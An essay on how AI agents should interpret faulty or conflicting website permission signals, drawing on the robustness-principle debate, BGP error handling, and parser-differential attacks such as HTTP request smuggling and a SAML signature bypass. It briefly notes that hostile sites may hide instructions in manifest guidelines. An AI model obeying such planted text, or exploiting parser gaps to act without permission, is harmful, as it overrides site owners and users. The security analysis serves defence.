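# Should AI agents read permission signals liberally or strictly?

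## What permission signals are and how they fail

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening web pages, filling in forms, running commands and, if someone has given it a payment method, buying things. A permission signal is anything that indicates whether an agent may take an action, from a machine-readable file on a website to a sentence in a user's instructions. These signals are often missing, garbled or contradictory, and the agent still has to decide what to do when they are.

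Suppose a user in a small office asks an agent to reorder printer ink from the usual online shop, where the agent has an account and a stored card. Several parties have a say in what the agent may do. The user's request permits some spending but gives no limit. The operator, the company or developer that deploys the agent, has set rules on which tools the agent may use freely. The toolmaker, who wrote the payment tool, may have labelled it as one that spends real money. The site owner, in this case the shop, publishes a policy file for automated visitors, but the file contains a mistake.

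Signals differ in what happens when an agent disregards them. Kilo's *Agent Permissions*, the documentation of a coding agent, describes rules that allow a tool call (run it without asking), ask (prompt a person first) or deny it (block it). A developer can let the agent edit only text documents in one format, and the software will block any other edit the model attempts. Most signals from websites are advisory, meaning they state what the owner wants but leave the visitor technically free to ignore it. A barrier, such as a login page, a CAPTCHA puzzle or a server's "403 Forbidden" response, is meant to stop visitors whether or not they agree.

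Site owners have recently relied on barriers. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the lack of a standard way to state finer permissions, such as allowing an agent to check availability but not pay. It distinguishes compliant agents, which follow a site's policies if given the chance, from rule-breaking ones. The big search engines have mostly obeyed advisory files, while data scrapers have often ignored them. How to read a faulty signal matters in practice only for compliant agents, since rule-breaking agents disregard clear signals too.

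### Three formats for websites

Robots.txt, which dates from 1994, is a plain text file at the top level of a website. It lists the paths that crawlers, the programs search engines use to collect pages, should avoid. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made the convention a formal internet standard in 2022. Each group of lines in the file starts with one or more "User-agent" lines that name crawlers, or use an asterisk for all of them, followed by "Allow" and "Disallow" lines that each give a path. If several of these paths match an address, the line with the longest one applies. If none match, the crawler may fetch the page. On a shop's website, a file with "Disallow: /" and "Allow: /ink/" therefore allows crawlers to visit the ink pages but not the rest of the site.

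The robots.txt grammar covers only access to addresses, so an owner cannot use it to permit a purchase on condition that a person confirms it. Koster and colleagues also state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The file may not even apply to the ink errand. Google treats the protocol as inapplicable to its user-controlled crawlers, such as the ones behind feed subscriptions, and an agent shopping for one person looks more like those than like a search engine.

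AIPREF, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a vocabulary for what AI systems may do with content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use: training a generative model, giving content to such a model as input, and search. A publisher marks a category with y or n, and so uses "train-ai=n" to ask developers not to train on the material. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) specifies two places for the statement, a "Content-Usage" header that the server sends with a page and a new type of line in robots.txt. For each category, the recipient gets one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown.

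AIPREF's output will be advisory as well, because the group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, puts technical enforcement out of scope. The page gives August 2026 as the target for submitting both documents for publication, but the September draft of the vocabulary still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. In early November the co-chair, Mark Nottingham, asked the group's mailing list about a further meeting in February 2027. The vocabulary covers content, not clicks, but it could still affect the ink errand, because the agent reads a product page by giving it to a generative model. Keller and Thomson exempt only material that the user provides directly. Whether pointing the agent to a web address counts as providing the page is an open issue in the draft.

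Marro and colleagues propose agent-permissions.json, a manifest file in which a website states what automated visitors may do there, including what they may click. Each element rule combines a verb such as "click_element" or "submit_form", a selector that identifies parts of a page, and a value that allows or forbids the action. A rule can also carry conditions, such as a rate limit, permitted hours or a person's confirmation. Plain-language guidelines cover conduct that can't be tied to a single button, such as sending unsolicited messages.

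A site's element rules are advisory, but the agent's browser software can enforce them by checking the rules before each click and blocking forbidden clicks. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library to support this. The site's guidelines go into the model's prompt, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. A hostile site could also hide instructions in the guidelines, so Marro and colleagues advise treating the text as untrusted.

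The Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json* page, which labels the format a work in progress, includes a sample file that would nearly suit the ink shop. The file lets an agent click the "buy" button between 08:00 and 20:00 UTC, but requires a person's explicit confirmation before the agent fills in the email field of the checkout form.

### Missing, malformed and conflicting signals

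A signal is missing when none reaches the agent. The ink shop may have published no policy, or one that does not cover purchases. It may also have used a format the agent's software does not support, in which case, as Keller and Thomson point out, the recipient does not know about a preference that exists.

A signal is malformed when it breaks the rules of its format, as when the shop's owner types "Disalow" for "Disallow". Signals conflict when two or more give incompatible instructions. The shop's robots.txt might close the checkout to agents while its agent-permissions.json lets them press "buy". Conflict can also arise within a single scheme. In February 2026, a newcomer to the IETF mailing list asked what should happen if the AIPREF header on a page and the AIPREF line in robots.txt gave opposite preferences.

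Google staff found malformed robots.txt files when they used a public archive of web crawls to study which rules sites write. Search Engine Journal's *Google May Expand Unsupported Robots.txt Rules List* (April 2026) reports that they found common misspellings of "disallow" and files that contain a web page's code instead of rules. The article gives no rates, so we can't tell from it how often errors affect a rule as important as one on a checkout. According to Chrome for Developers' *robots.txt is not valid*, search engines that meet a malformed file may skip public pages, or may crawl pages that the owner did not want in search results.

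Careful authors produce invalid files too. Marro and colleagues list "metadata" and "resource_rules" as the mandatory parts of agent-permissions.json. The working group's schema, the formal template that software uses to check a file, requires "metadata" and "strict". A shop that followed the paper exactly and left out "strict" would publish a file that fails the group's check.

Whatever the fault, an agent can act, refuse, ask a person, or do a narrower version of the task. For the ink, it might fill the basket and leave payment to the user. Marro and colleagues describe a similar travel assistant, which can check seats but needs human approval to confirm or pay for a booking. Kilo's three settings correspond to acting, asking and refusing. None covers the narrower version, which is harder to write as a fixed rule because it depends on the task and which part of it is in doubt.

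Sometimes the permission check itself fails, for example because the server that holds the policy file does not respond. A system fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it blocks the action. A default, by contrast, applies when the check has run but no readable signal settles the matter. Under default allow the agent acts, and under default deny it does not. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a default allow for edits in folders outside the project. No standard rule covers those folders, so the agent edits files there without a prompt unless someone adds a rule.

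A program can fail closed and still default to allow. Kleineidam's *robotparser.py* (2000), the robots.txt reader that comes with Python, refuses every request until it has read the site's file or found that none exists. If the file has no rule for the visitor, the program allows access.

### Reading a signal and choosing a default

An agent that receives a faulty signal has to decide how hard to try to work out what it meant, and what to do if the meaning stays unknown. These decisions are separate, though people often assume that an agent that reads strictly must also be cautious. Lenient reading means working out what the signal probably meant. Network engineers associate this habit with Jon Postel's robustness principle, which advises being conservative in what one sends and liberal in what one accepts. Strict reading means giving effect only to what follows the format exactly. Either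 way of reading can go with default allow or default deny, which makes four combinations.

Suppose two shops each misspell a rule in robots.txt. The first shop's file has only one rule, addressed to all crawlers: "Disalow: /checkout". The second closes its whole site with a correct "Disallow: /" and then tries to reopen the checkout with "Alow: /checkout". The table shows whether an agent that honours robots.txt would enter each checkout.

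| Reading | Default | First shop: "Disalow: /checkout" | Second shop: "Alow: /checkout" after "Disallow: /" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Allow | Stays out | Enters |
| Lenient | Deny | Stays out | Enters |
| Strict | Allow | Enters | Stays out |
| Strict | Deny | Stays out | Stays out |

At the first shop, only strict reading with default allow lets the agent in. The agent discards the misspelt line, has no rule left, and enters despite a prohibition that any human reader would have understood, so strict reading produces the more permissive result. At the second shop the effect reverses because the typing error is in a permission. A lenient agent supplies the missing letter and enters, while a strict one stays out. The default doesn't matter there, since the correct "Disallow: /" already gives the agent a rule to follow. Strict reading with default deny keeps the agent out of both checkouts,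 but at the second it ignores a permission that the owner evidently meant to give.

Existing parsers give different results for the first shop. Python's parser matches rule names exactly, so it skips "Disalow: /checkout" and reports the page as open. Folyd (2020), in *robotstxt-with-cache*, translated Google's parser into the programming language Rust. That version accepts five misspellings of "disallow", including "disalow", so it reports the page as closed. Google said it published its own parser because of differences like this. The standard offers little help, because Koster and colleagues mention tolerating misspellings only for lines outside the protocol itself, such as pointers to a site map.

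The Rust version has no list of accepted misspellings for "allow", so it skips "Alow" and leaves the second shop's checkout closed. In effect it reads prohibitions leniently and permissions strictly, which keeps the crawler out of both shops even though robots.txt defaults to allow. The reason may be that site owners misspell "disallow" more often, rather than deliberate caution, since the comments in the code mention only "typical typos". Gary Illyes, who works on the parser at Google, said in 2026 that he would probably expand the list of typos it accepts.

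The three web formats also handle the two questions differently. Robots.txt has a fixed default, allow, but parsers vary in how leniently they read it. For AIPREF, Keller and Thomson prescribe a very strict reading and take no position on the default. The capital letters in "Train-AI=n" are enough to make the preference unknown, even though whoever wrote it plainly objected to training. Whether training goes ahead then depends on the default each developer has chosen. In agent-permissions.json, the site owner sets the default with the "strict" field, where "true" forbids any action that no rule covers and "false" allows it. Despite its name, the field does not affect how strictly an agent should read a faulty rule.

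The working group instructs agents to treat a manifest that fails the schema check as absent and to draw no additional permissions from it. This protects a site from agents that would read a broken file as permission, but it does less for a site whose broken file contained restrictions. If the ink shop forgets the "strict" field in a manifest that requires human confirmation at checkout, an agent following these instructions ignores that requirement along with the rest of the file. If its operator already lets it fill in forms and pay, it can complete the order without asking anyone.

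## The networking debate over lenient reading

Network engineers adopted lenient reading as a design rule around 1980 and have argued about it ever since. Their debate is about protocols, the rules by which programs exchange messages, rather than permissions. But the designers of permission files now face several of the same choices, and network engineers have decades of experience with independently written programs that tolerate each other's mistakes.

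### From Postel to RFC 1958

Jon Postel edited many of the internet's early specifications, which appeared in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). One of them, the *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), defined TCP, which gives two computers a reliable stream of data. In it, Postel told programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others".

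Postel gave the reason in a companion specification for the Internet Protocol, which carries data in small packets called datagrams. He had tried to be explicit but accepted that people might interpret the text differently. The 1981 revision, available as Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *RFC 791*, requires a program to take care to send well-formed datagrams and to accept any datagram it can interpret, without objecting to technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". The slogan leaves out the condition that the meaning be clear, which limits how far a program should guess.

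By 1989 the writers of internet standards no longer assumed friendly senders. Robert Braden, who edited the IETF's *RFC 1122* (1989), repeated the principle but told programmers to expect a network full of "malevolent entities" whose packets are meant to do as much harm as possible. Tolerance here meant surviving bad input. If a specification defines four error codes and a fifth arrives, the program may log it but must not fail. Braden also expanded the conservative half of the principle, telling programmers to avoid legal but obscure features that might cause problems in other people's software and to help limit the disruption from misbehaving computers. He urged vendors to ship default settings that follow the standard, even where other settings would accommodate faulty programs.

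RFC 1958, a 1996 statement of the internet's design principles, went further, telling programs to tolerate faulty input and, when in doubt, to discard it silently, with no error message unless the specification requires one. This combines lenient reading with a cautious default, since a program that can't interpret a message does nothing with it. Later critics objected that the sender never learns of the mistake.

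### The case for tolerance

Eric Allman wrote the mail program Sendmail while the standard for internet mail was still taking shape. In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, Allman (2011) explains that experience on the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, had shown how hard it was to get independently written programs to work together. Part of the problem was that specifications could leave cases undefined. Suppose a standard defines the value of field X when option A is on, but not when A is off. One programmer sets X to zero, while another leaves whatever was there before. A receiver that ignores X whenever A is off will work with both.

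The same habit makes upgrades possible. If a later version of the standard uses field X for a new option B, old receivers that ignore X still work, although they can't provide the new function. Receivers that required X to be zero would reject every message that used option B. In a defence of Postel that Schulzrinne (2019) quotes on an IETF mailing list, the engineer Andrew Malis describes this as the real purpose of the principle. It lets people change a protocol without a "flag day", on which everyone has to switch at once. APNIC's *Lessons learned from the robustness principle* (2019) adds that people were still using very old systems such as Windows XP and complaining about forced updates, so the principle seemed sound in this respect.

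Another defence treats the principle as a rule for acting under uncertainty. Joe Touch (2017), also writing to an IETF list, called it an admission of agnosticism, meaning that a program that does not know what the other side intends should react conservatively. Touch accepted that a program may fail on bad input but objected to failure on input that is merely undefined. A new field unknown to an old program, for example, may be correct.

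### Protocol decay and the case for visible errors

Some of Postel's colleagues disagreed with him from early on. Jack Haverty (2019) recalls in *The Postel Principle* that he argued with Postel several times, and lost, when both sat on the board that oversaw the internet's architecture. He wanted people to report and fix bugs, with a workaround in the meantime if possible, because hidden bugs would be harder to repair later.

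Marshall Rose (2001), in *On the Design of Application Protocols*, described how lenient reading hides errors. At first, a new program usually communicates with only some existing programs. If those are lenient, nobody notices its errors, and it comes into limited use. The same happens with several other new programs. Eventually the faulty programs communicate with stricter ones, and their errors start to cause failures. Rose therefore recommended explicit consistency checks in protocols, even if they reduce performance somewhat.

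Allman added that the principle dated from an "Internet of cooperators" and that attackers could now place arbitrary data almost anywhere. But Allman did not want strictness everywhere. The mail standard requires programs to accept lines of up to 998 characters, and accepting longer ones is probably harmless. A program that checks digital certificates, however, should reject any character that does not belong in one, since it could be part of an attack. Sendmail once "fixed" sender addresses that lacked a domain name by adding the local one, which worked in most companies but not on servers that handled mail for many organisations. Allman concluded that engineers should apply the principle in moderation. Security researchers, including Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), proposed amending it in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*.

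Martin Thomson, then at Mozilla, attacked the principle more directly. His first draft, *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim* (2015), conceded that tolerance might help programs work together in the short term but argued that the long-term damage outweighs this benefit. The argument eventually became RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), a document of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which advises on the internet's overall design. Thomson and Schinazi call the damage protocol decay. Programmers add code to cope with other programs' errors, so the errors cause no trouble and nobody fixes them. Once enough programs depend on the errors, every new program has to reproduce or tolerate them, whatever the specification says.

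Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser opens a connection with a message that can list extensions in any order. Some widely used servers closed the connection if the last extension in the list was empty, so browser makers had to make sure it never was. These servers were too strict, since the message they rejected was valid. The example therefore supports a slightly different claim from the one in the titles of the critics' papers. It supports the claim that accommodating a fault entrenches it, whether the faulty program accepts too much or too little.

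An earlier version of the draft, Thomson's *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (2018), also discusses JSON, the data format in which sites write agent-permissions.json. The original JSON specification did not define what happens when the same name appears twice in one object, and programs handled this differently. A revision did not fix the problem. A stricter variant then banned the problematic constructions, but few parsers adopted it. If a manifest sets "strict" to true on one line and false on another, two agents could therefore read opposite defaults from it, a disagreement known as a parser differential.

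Thomson and Schinazi infer from widely used protocols that a protocol can settle at two stable points, one strict and one tolerant. If most programs enforce the specification, a faulty newcomer fails almost everywhere, and its developer has to correct it. A strict newcomer has the opposite problem when most programs tolerate faults, because it fails to work with many of them until its developer loosens it. A single developer therefore gains little by departing from what the others do. Thomson and Schinazi describe these incentives but don't measure how often protocols settle at either point. The incentives still explain why tolerance is hard to withdraw later, and why they consider early leniency the most harmful, since later programs have to work with whatever the early ones accept.

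Their remedy is active maintenance, in which designers and programmers keep revising both the specification and the software. Strictness supports this by making faults visible. A programmer finds a bug quickly when the connection fails with a clear error message, but has no reason to look for it if the connection succeeds. Thomson and Schinazi credit the error messages in QUIC, a newer transport protocol, with helping developers improve their software, and an error code in HTTP/2 with improving security across deployed systems, but they give no figures for either effect.

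They also attach conditions. Strict programs must be common enough that newcomers will meet them, and the specification must support their strictness, or people will build workarounds. Someone who can fix the error must also hear about it. Allman describes an early event where this worked well. Engineers from competing companies spent 11 days in one room getting their versions of a file-sharing protocol to work together. By the end, most systems worked with all the others, and the engineers had fixed many bugs and improved the standard.

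### How the criticism softened

In May 2019 a new version of Thomson's draft, by then under the IAB's name, started a long argument on the IETF's architecture list. Deborah Brungard, whose message Warren Kumari (2019) quotes, objected that the draft blamed Postel for sloppy programming. She said that engineers who work on routing, the process of finding paths between networks, already had clear rules for extensions and relied on the principle because they couldn't replace all their equipment at once. Barry Leiba sided with Thomson. He argued that because mail programs accepted badly formed messages, people kept sending them, which eventually harmed the integrity of the mail system. If the programs had been strict from the start, he said, the faulty senders would have been fixed or abandoned.

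Malis answered that these senders had broken the other half of the principle, which tells them to be strict in what they send. That is a fair defence of Postel's wording, but the incentive problem remains because a lenient receiver spares careless senders the consequences of ignoring their half. Leiba also suspected that the disagreement depended on which part of the network people worked on. In this view, low-level protocols had never been very liberal, and the principle works only when people use it sparingly.

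Kumari argued that programmers should use judgement. Ignoring the principle completely would make protocols hard to extend, but following it without limit would let Kumari send a badly garbled greeting and expect the recipient to cope. Another participant found the draft useful as a warning against relying on the principle blindly but thought its title and recommendation went too far, and suggested saying that engineers "can often" avoid the principle.

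The same thread contains a case against too much strictness. Christian Huitema pointed out that IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, lets senders add extra headers to a packet. Many routers slow down or drop such packets, although they are valid. Henning Schulzrinne replied that this was an inverse robustness problem, where important but "lazy" programs make documented features unusable.

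In July 2022, Thomson and Schinazi still argued in the abstract of their draft, *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (2022), that engineers of a maintained protocol can and should avoid the principle. That October, Schinazi announced a "significant change in tone" in response to feedback, in a message titled *draft-iab-protocol-maintenance-09* (2022). According to minutes of the IAB (2023), he considered many of the later comments either not actionable or not about the latest version, and asked for a vote.

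The published RFC is milder. Thomson and Schinazi accept that software must withstand defects and attacks, and criticize only the tolerance of input that the specification does not cover. They no longer consider such tolerance best practice "in all scenarios". Their advice applies only where people can update the software, and they concede that some systems are rarely or never updated. Where changes take a long time to deploy, they allow temporary workarounds but ask for a documented plan to remove them. Even so, the RFC records that the board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because of concerns about how widely the guidance applies.

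### Two middle courses

HTML, the language of web pages, shows how programs can be lenient without each having to guess. Browsers have long accepted faulty pages, such as ones that lack closing tags. Allman considered this a nightmare for anyone building a complex page, because browsers could differ on where the missing tag belonged. The current HTML standard specifies how a browser must process faulty markup. If an author opens bold and then italic text but closes the bold first, every browser that follows the standard builds the same page.

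Thomson and Schinazi see a reason for flexibility in HTML, since many people who write it are not experts. They distinguish this from Postel's principle because compatibility depends on the specification rather than on programmers making the same guesses. The drawback is that the standard is very long and detailed. One participant in the 2019 thread found web standards of this kind incomprehensible, but thought the approach worked for a community that had inherited so much faulty material.

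A site owner who edits robots.txt by hand is like an amateur who writes a web page. The robots.txt standard could list the misspellings of "disallow" that every parser must accept. Python's parser and Google's, which now treat "Disalow: /checkout" differently, would then treat it the same way. The reading would still be lenient, but site owners could predict the result.

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) offers a different compromise. Networks use it to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Routers send their neighbours updates that contain routes and attributes describing them. Under the original rules, a router that received a malformed attribute from a neighbour had to reset the whole session and so lost every route it had learned from that neighbour. Chen, Scudder and colleagues (2015), in *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages*, explain why this was a bad rule. The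 reset removed valid routes as well as faulty ones. It could also affect routers that had nothing to do with the mistake. Routers may pass on attributes they don't recognise without checking them, so a faulty attribute could travel through several networks and multiply before causing resets. Thomson and Schinazi say that many operators had never fully implemented the rule.

Chen and colleagues therefore set out four responses of varying strength. The right-hand column of the table shows how each one would apply to an agent that finds a fault in a website's manifest.

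| Response in BGP | What the router loses | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the session | All routes from that neighbour | Leave the whole site alone |
| Disable one address family | All routes of one type, such as IPv6 | Stop one type of action, such as submitting forms |
| Treat as withdrawn | The routes in the faulty message | Treat the affected permission as withdrawn |
| Discard the attribute | The faulty attribute only | Ignore the faulty field and apply the rest |

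For most faults in important attributes, the router now treats the routes in that message as withdrawn and keeps the session open. It may discard an attribute and carry on only if the attribute doesn't affect which routes it chooses. If one message contains several faults that call for different responses, the router uses the strongest one. If it can't read which routes the message concerns, it must disable the address family or reset the session. Decraene and Scudder were still working on that problem in *NLRI Error handling* (2025).

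Treating a route as withdrawn differs from ignoring the faulty message. BGP updates are incremental, so a router that ignored a faulty one could keep using an older route that is no longer valid. An agent could make the same mistake with permissions. Suppose the ink shop publishes a new manifest to close its checkout, but the file contains an error. An agent that ignores the new file and relies on its saved copy of the old one will keep buying.

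The BGP approach would also handle the manifest without a "strict" field better than the working group's instructions, under which an agent ignores the whole file. An agent that copied BGP would keep the rules it can read, including the requirement for human confirmation at checkout. It would give up only the actions that no rule covers, which the missing field might have permitted.

Chen and colleagues warn that this narrower response can leave routers within a network with inconsistent routes, so that data travels in loops or is lost. They expect this to be rare and prefer it to resets. They also require routers to log the entire faulty message so that someone can investigate.

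### From messages to permissions

Postel's advice concerned understanding messages, not granting access. A computer that accepts a slightly faulty datagram usually delivers some data, but an agent that accepts a faulty permission may spend money or change someone else's records. Thomson and Schinazi treat it as necessary for robustness that invalid input not let its sender do things that would otherwise be forbidden. With permission files, the reader may benefit instead. If an agent is buying ink for its user, for example, reading the shop's misspelled "Alow: /checkout" as permission favours the user.

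Language models also make more lenient reading possible. Kumari used the garbled greeting as an example of something no recipient should have to cope with, but a language model could probably understand it. An agent can often work out the likely meaning of a signal easily, but it is harder to decide whether that is enough to act on.

The other half of Postel's principle bears on that decision. The 1980 wording asks programs to be conservative in what they "do", whereas later versions have the narrower "send". Clicking and paying are things an agent does, so someone who applied the whole principle to agents could ask them to read generously but act cautiously. Touch's advice to react conservatively when the other side's intent is unknown also supports acting cautiously. This stretches the original meaning, though, since Postel explained conservative behaviour as sending well-formed datagrams.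 Allman also shows that opposite choices can both count as conservative. A program that forwards a message might clear a field it doesn't understand, or pass it on untouched. For access that nobody has clearly granted, security engineers have a rule called fail-safe defaults, which does not depend on Postel's principle.

The advice on unknown fields needs the most care. Braden wanted software to carry on when it met an undefined code, which is sensible for an error code but can be unsafe for a permission. Suppose a later version of agent-permissions.json lets a shop add a spending limit to the "buy" button. An older agent that skips the unfamiliar field would see permission to buy without any limit. BGP's rule for discarding attributes suggests a safer approach, in which an agent may ignore an unknown field only if the field cannot affect whether an action is allowed. The format would then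 have to mark which fields are safe to skip.

### Does the site owner see the error?

The argument for strictness assumes that someone who can correct a failure will notice it. When an encrypted connection fails, the people at both ends notice. But an agent that reads a policy file normally sends no feedback about the file's contents, so the owner has to infer a mistake from visitors' behavior.

For search engines this is sometimes possible. If the shop's owner types "Disalow: /checkout" and a search engine reads the file strictly, the checkout pages may turn up in search results, where the owner can find them. If the search engine tolerates the misspelling, the pages stay out of the results and the file appears to work. A shopping agent built on Python's strict parser then enters the checkout pages anyway. Rose described this sequence, in which a lenient reader hides a fault until a stricter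 one arrives.

Shopping agents make a misspelling harder for the owner to notice. If a strict agent ignores the misspelt prohibition, the owner sees an order much like any other, and if it ignores a misspelt permission, no order arrives and the owner sees nothing. Thomson and Schinazi consider programs with human users well suited to exposing errors, and a shopping agent can report the fault to its user, but that user can't edit the file.

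Schulzrinne described a related imbalance among programmers. Developers test against a large company's lenient server, see no errors and release their software. Small developers then have little hope of persuading the large company to change, so they can't rely on Schinazi and Thomson's remedy of contacting the person responsible. Schulzrinne concluded that the makers of dominant programs have a particular responsibility. For websites, the large parties are search engines and agent developers. They could notify site owners of faults, but would need a way to avoid sending a small shop thousands of identical complaints.

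An agent's developer can change its software within days, while a site owner may leave a policy file untouched for years, so RFC 9413's assumption about updates holds only for the agent's side. Digital archivists have the same difficulty with old files. *Postel's Law again* (2017), a blog post on digital preservation, argues that most objections to the principle do not apply to people who only receive material.

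Thomson also co-wrote both AIPREF drafts, and their strict treatment of "Train-AI=n" fits the argument in RFC 9413. The format is new, so few existing files would break, and early leniency could entrench bad habits. But the publisher who typed those capital letters gets no error message and may never learn that a developer trained on the material. Here, strict reading removes the publisher's protection without providing the feedback that is supposed to justify strictness.

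Checking a file before publication would show any error to the person who can fix it. Schulzrinne wanted strict syntax checkers for this purpose, and the working group's schema for agent-permissions.json can serve as one. If the ink shop's owner checked the manifest against it, they would learn about the missing "strict" field before any agent read the file.

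## Malformed signals and their security costs

A syntax check before publication catches honest mistakes, but some people break a format on purpose, looking for faults that one program detects and another misses. Security researchers have studied such attacks for two decades, mostly in systems unrelated to AI agents. Their findings apply to agents because an agent also checks a permission in one step and acts on it in another.

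### Checking one thing and acting on another

Many systems use one component to check a request and another to carry it out. This is safe only if both interpret the request the same way. Otherwise, an attacker can search for input that the checker accepts as harmless but the other component interprets differently. This kind of disagreement is called a parser differential. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formalised the technique of exploiting it as the "parse tree differential attack".

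HTTP request smuggling is a well-known example. Large websites often place a front-end server between their visitors and the back-end server that processes their requests. The front end checks requests and forwards them one after another over a shared connection, so the back end must work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1 offers two ways to mark the end. A Content-Length header gives the size of the request's body, while a Transfer-Encoding header can indicate that the body comes in pieces and ends with an empty one. If a request contains both headers and they conflict, the two servers may divide the data at different points. The back end may then process part of an approved request's body as a new request that the front end never checked.

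Amit Klein and three colleagues described HTTP request smuggling in 2005, and Y-Security's *Testing for HTTP Request Smuggling* (2026) still tells testers how to look for it. When a message has both Transfer-Encoding and Content-Length headers, the HTTP/1.1 standard gives Transfer-Encoding priority but adds that the message "ought to be handled as an error" (quoted in *Body and Framing*). Securing's *HTTP request smuggling attack. Is it a vulnerability still worth considering?* warns that older versions of the standard were more liberal, and advises that the back end should receive the request only as the front end understood it. New gaps still turn up, and Schwartz (2026) added requirements for data that a client sends before the server has agreed to switch to another protocol.

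A more recent case involves the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), which lets people log in once, for example with their employer, and use other services. The employer's identity provider sends the service a statement that names the user. The statement passes through the user's browser, so it has to be protected against changes. To do this, the provider computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the statement, and signs a block of data that contains the digest. The service should check that the digest matches the statement and that the signature matches the block.

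In late 2024, GitHub was considering ruby-saml, an open-source library that makes these checks. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* describes how one of its own researchers and an outside one both noticed that the library used two parsers for XML, the format of SAML messages. Each then worked out how to write a document in which the parsers found different signatures. The library verified a genuine signature on a genuine block and separately compared a forged statement with a digest that nobody had signed, and both checks passed. Anyone with one valid signature from an organisation could log in as any of its users.

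GitHub points out that the library would have been safe, even with two parsers, if it had taken the digest from the block whose signature it had just verified. Lenient reading also contributed to at least one of the attacks, because one parser recorded errors in the document but continued, and the library never checked them. The maintainer released a fix in March 2025 that kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken other people's software. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* describes a later bypass of a patched version that still used both parsers. The bypass worked partly because a component returned an empty result instead of failing.

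Developers of AI agents have met the same problem in permission settings. ConnectOnion's *Three Labels Were One Decision* (2026) describes an agent framework that had accumulated several names for its permission levels. Software could translate one name into another, but every translation became "a second policy engine". During an upgrade, an old browser and a new host could use the same label for different permissions. The developers therefore reduced the labels to three, "read-only", "auto" and "full-access", and stopped translating old ones. An unknown label now resets to "auto", which keeps an outdated label from granting full access. But if an old label had limited an agent to reading, the reset would presumably give that agent more freedom.

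### The language-theoretic argument

Testing alone may not remove such disagreements, and Sassaman and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They treat a protocol's valid messages as a formal language, a set of strings that a grammar defines. The program that reads incoming messages is a recogniser, which must accept the strings in the set and reject all others.

How hard it is to recognise valid input depends on the grammar. For the simplest languages, called regular, a recogniser needs only a fixed amount of memory. Context-free languages allow brackets within brackets, so the recogniser also has to track which ones are still open. In context-sensitive languages, whether one part is valid can depend on another part far away, so a programmer who checks a single value may not have enough information to judge it. For still more complex languages the problem is undecidable, so no program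 can give the right answer in every case, however much it is tested.

The theory also affects how to read Postel, who asked programs to accept faulty messages only where the meaning is still clear. Sassaman and colleagues argue that a message's clarity depends on which other messages the protocol allows, since those are what it might be confused with. The misspelling "Disalow" is clear because robots.txt has only a handful of rule names and "Disallow" is much closer than the rest. A damaged length field is more dangerous, since the program uses it to find where the next field begins and may misread everything that follows. The Content-Length header in request smuggling is a length field.

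Their amendment changes Postel's "liberal" to "definite", giving "Be definite about what you accept". They also say programmers should generate the recogniser from the grammar instead of writing checks by hand, and should give input-handling code as little computational power as possible, which in practice means keeping formats regular or at most context-free. They warn that "authentication is no substitution for recognition". The SAML flaws later illustrated this, because the signature was genuine but the library had not established what it covered.

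A program that is definite about what it accepts can still be lenient, since a shared list of accepted misspellings, as suggested earlier for robots.txt, only makes the grammar slightly larger. However, Sassaman and colleagues argue from theory and examples, and don't estimate what share of security flaws comes from overly complex input.

### How permission formats treat bad input

Permission formats are mostly simple enough to satisfy this advice, but they handle faults very differently. For robots.txt, Koster and colleagues require crawlers to try to parse each line and use the rules that can be parsed. A typing error therefore usually invalidates only one line, and the rest of the file stays in force.

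An error in a "User-agent" line does more damage, because crawlers should ignore rules that belong to no group. If the ink shop's file begins with "User-agnt: *", a crawler that skips this line should also ignore the prohibitions directly below it. If the misspelt line comes later in the file, the rules below it join the previous group and may bind the wrong crawler.

Smerity (2022), who wrote a robots.txt parser, found files that contained null bytes, server configuration and what looked like encoded images. Smerity argues that even when the file is broken, in practice "it's your fault" if you crawl a site whose owner asked you not to, though a purist might say that a crawler may ignore a broken file.

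Google's parser works similarly. As described earlier, its Rust translation accepts five misspellings of "disallow" and none of "allow". ContentKing (2019), a company that monitors websites, found the same imbalance in Google's original code and concluded that Google prefers to err towards not crawling. ContentKing cautioned that the published code differed from what Google was running at the time, but Google's current documentation states that the library parses files exactly as its production crawler does.

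The code handles permissions less strictly than this suggests. Folyd's *robotstxt-with-cache*, the Rust translation, checks only the beginning of each rule name, so it treats any name that starts with "allow" as a permission. An owner who wrote "Allowed by request only: /checkout" would open the checkout to crawlers, even if another line closed the rest of the site. The parser also accepts a space in place of a missing colon, in permissions as well as prohibitions. If it recognises nothing in a file, it imposes no restrictions. One test in *robotstxt*, another of Folyd's translations, supplies a shell script instead of a robots.txt file and passes only if the crawler is allowed access.

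AIPREF leaves far less to the programmer, because Keller and Thomson specify what each fault produces. Two programs that follow the draft should always read a statement the same way, but that reading can be the reverse of what the publisher wanted. A preference must be the bare letter y or n. If a publisher writes search="n", the quotation marks turn the letter into a text string, and the preference becomes unknown. The draft doesn't class this as an error. An application that treats unknown as allowed will then use the page for search, although the publisher tried to disallow that.

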